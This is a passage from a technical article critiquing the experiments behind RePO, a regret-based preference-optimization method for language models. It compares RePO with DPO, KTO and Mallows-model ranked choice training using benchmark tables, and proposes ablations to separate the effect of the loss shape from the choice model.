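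Without D_t, RePO is the same as DPO. D_t also disappears if one treats the whole answer as a single action, because nothing follows it. RePO therefore depends on what counts as an action, unlike the regret preference model of Knox and colleagues. If each token is an action, RePO counts the writer's expected later mistakes again at each earlier token.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on general chat and mathematics data. For chat, four Qwen models answered about 16,000 prompts and GPT-5-mini rated the answers. The top-rated answer was labeled preferred, and one of the other three, chosen at random, was labeled rejected. For mathematics, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic check against the known answer separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

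The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method inspired by prospect theory. The Arena-Hard row shows the percentage of wins against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4.1. The other rows show the percentage of math problems solved.

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
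| | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition math) | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| Minerva (unfamiliar math) | 1.7B | 16.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 |
| | 4B | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, RePO's win rate after correcting for answer length was 37% with the smaller model and 55% with the larger, compared with 24% and 33% for DPO. KTO came within 3 points of RePO at both sizes.

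RePO beats DPO by a large margin on chat but has no clear lead over KTO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO scored higher than RePO on all five math benchmarks. When the researchers sampled new answers with five random seeds, KTO's average was higher on eight of the ten combinations of model and math benchmark. These seeds varied only the answers, so the tests don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

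For Llama models, the researchers used a version of the method that needs no information about the model that wrote the solutions, because Llama splits text into tokens differently from Qwen. After training on the Qwen solutions with this version, the base Llama 3.1 8B model solved 62.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.6% after KTO and 44.5% after DPO. The instruction-tuned model improved from 42.2% to 46.5% on MATH, compared with 42.8% after KTO. On GSM8K, its score fell from 82.0% to 80.4%, while KTO raised it to 84.6%.

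The conference abstract of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* mentions "human-annotated preference datasets", but the paper's appendix describes only labels from GPT-5-mini and the answer checker. The checker's labels depend on whether a solution is right, not on how it might have continued, so success on those labels can't show that people judge by regret.

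The tuning in the math comparison also favored RePO. The researchers tuned only RePO and its variant, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. On the chat data, they tuned every method and used the same learning rate for all. DPO's results also vary within the paper. In the main comparison, the larger model solved 56.7% of MATH when trained with DPO, almost 9 points less than with RePO. In a later experiment, the DPO score was 63.7% and the gap was less than 2 points.

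### A simpler explanation for the extra term

In practice, RePO estimates D_t from the rest of the recorded answer. At each token, it adds the average of

log π(o) − log μ(o)

over all later tokens, where μ is the model that wrote them. Training can't change log μ(o), so that part only shifts the margin by which the preferred answer has to win. The remaining part is the likelihood of the text under the model in training.

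Summing these averages gives the extra weight on each token. In a 200-token answer, the first token gains none, a token in the middle gains about 0.7, and the last gains about 5.9, while DPO gives every token a weight of 1. RePO therefore resembles DPO with extra likelihood training concentrated on the end of each answer. Math solutions usually end with the result, where a correct solution is sure to differ from an incorrect one, so the extra weight might help for that reason alone.

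One of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the full solution beats the shortened one. With the smaller model, DPO's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that RePO already contains a human-like preference for finished reasoning. But the two texts in each pair differ only in their endings, so the shared part cancels in DPO's loss. The new pairs therefore just make the endings of correct solutions more likely, and RePO already puts extra weight on those endings.

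Results from the version of RePO without information about the writer support the same conclusion. This version sets log μ to zero, which leaves only the likelihood. It did about as well as full RePO on math tests with the Qwen models but 2 to 3 points worse on AlpacaEval 2, so the writer's probabilities may help somewhat on chat.

Adding RePO's position-dependent likelihood term to DPO would reproduce the simplified RePO exactly, so useful comparisons would vary the term. If a version that gave every token equal extra weight, or one that swapped the writers' probabilities at random between answers, did equally well, the regret derivation would not explain the gain. SimPO, which scores answers by their average log-likelihood, would be another natural comparison, but the RePO experiments don't include it.

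### Prospect theory and the shape of the loss

KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, rather than from pairs. It compares each answer's log-ratio score with a reference point, the model's average divergence from its starting point. As the score rises past the reference point, the value of a good answer rises along an S-shaped curve, and the value of a bad answer falls along a similar curve. This follows prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In the RePO experiments, however, KTO gave gains and losses equal weight, so it did well there without loss aversion.

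*KTO* (2024) reports that changing only the shape of its loss, from the S-shaped 1 − σ to DPO's −log σ, lowered scores by 9.4 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and by 11.0 points on GSM8K. Removing the curvature altogether made performance on BBH collapse.

The two losses differ greatly on labels the model considers unlikely. If the model scores the chosen answer 4 points below the rejected one, the gradient of DPO's loss is about 56 times as large as that of the S-shaped loss, 1 − σ, applied to the same gap. If the scores are equal, it is only twice as large. The S-shaped loss largely ignores labels to which the model assigns very low probability, which helps if those labels are mistakes but hurts if they are the rare cases the model most needs to learn. A method can benefit from this effect regardless of which choice rule the raters follow.

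### Training on longer lists

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) comes closer to comparing choice models directly. Its method, ranked choice preference optimization, uses DPO's log-ratio as each answer's score and lets the developer choose the rule that turns scores into choices. Tang and Feng tested the multinomial logit and a Mallows-type model, which assumes that people start from one central ranking and randomly depart from it.

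In one version of the Mallows model, an option's chance of being chosen falls by a constant factor φ for each better option on the menu. If φ is 0.5, the better of two answers wins 67% of the time, however much better it is. With three answers, the best wins 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. Inserting an answer between two others changes their odds from 2:1 to 4:1, so the model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It still obeys regularity because it is a fixed distribution over rankings, and therefore can't produce a decoy effect.

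Tang and Feng generated several answers per prompt and ranked them with an existing reward model. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs, on the best of five answers, or on the top two of five in order. The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The last column uses new prompts from the same source as the training data.

| Feedback | Choice model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Familiar prompts |
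|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Logit (DPO) | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| | Mallows | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Best of five | Logit | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| | Mallows | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Top two of five | Logit | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| | Mallows | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |
| Top two, split into pairs | Logit (DPO) | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |

With the same feedback, the Mallows model beat the logit on three of the four measures in all three comparisons. But the logit did better in two of the three after correcting for length, so part of the Mallows advantage may come from longer answers. Results on other models were also mixed. With Gemma-2-9B, Mallows training on the top two had a higher raw AlpacaEval win rate than DPO (59.8% to 56.1%), but a lower one after the length correction (55.6% to 58.0%).

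Using the best of five answers instead of pairs raised the logit model's raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8 points and its Arena-Hard score by 3, but did not help after the length correction. Adding the second-best answer gave the logit model no clear further gain. The Mallows model improved less from longer lists because it already did well on pairs. Ranking the top three or four of five instead of the top two changed its Arena-Hard score by at most half a point.

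Splitting the rankings into pairs did more damage. A ranking of the top two of five answers implies seven pairs, and DPO trained on those pairs did worse on every measure than the logit trained on the original rankings. Splitting is harmless under the multinomial logit with enough data, so the worse results must come from the labels, which a fixed ranking produced, or from how training handles seven overlapping pairs.

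Even this comparison doesn't isolate the choice model. The exact Mallows loss counts the rejected answers that the policy scores above the chosen one. Because a count changes in jumps, Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth curve, and for pairs the result is

w × σ(score of rejected − score of chosen)

where w is larger for prompts on which they expect consistent choices. This is the same 1 − σ shape as in KTO. The Mallows model's lead on pairs could therefore come from the shape of the loss or the weighting of prompts. It can't come from a better description of human choices, because a reward model with one fixed score per answer made all the labels.

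The ranking of methods also depends on the setup. In Tang and Feng's tests, KTO did worse than DPO on all four measures, including Arena-Hard (25.8% against 32.6%). In the RePO tests, KTO beat DPO on Arena-Hard by 7 and 19 points.

### An ablation that would isolate the choice model

A test could separate the effect of the choice rule from that of the loss by varying each independently. Developers could train systems with the logit model and the Mallows model, using both a logarithmic loss and an S-shaped loss with each. Zhou and colleagues proved that many losses can be combined with many choice models, which suggests that this design is possible. If the S-shaped loss improved the systems, and the choice rule made no difference once the loss was fixed, the improvement would be due to the loss rather than the choice rule.

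A fair comparison would change only the choice model and keep everything else the same, including the answers, the starting model, the penalty for moving away from that model and the effort spent on tuning. Equal tuning effort matters more than identical settings, since a learning rate that works well for one loss may work poorly for another. The developers would also need to repeat the training several times and correct for answer length.

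The labels should come from several known rules as well as from people. If a regret-based method improves training because it describes the labeler correctly, its advantage should be largest on regret-based labels and shrink or reverse on labels from a Bradley-Terry rater. An equal advantage on both would suggest that the improvement comes from the loss or the regularization. Knox and colleagues tested each model on each type of label in small delivery tasks, but none of the language-model studies covered here did so.

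For human labels, developers should first check which rule better predicts choices held out of training, then whether the same rule trains the better policy. A rule that trained a better policy but predicted people's choices no better would still be useful, but only as a training technique.
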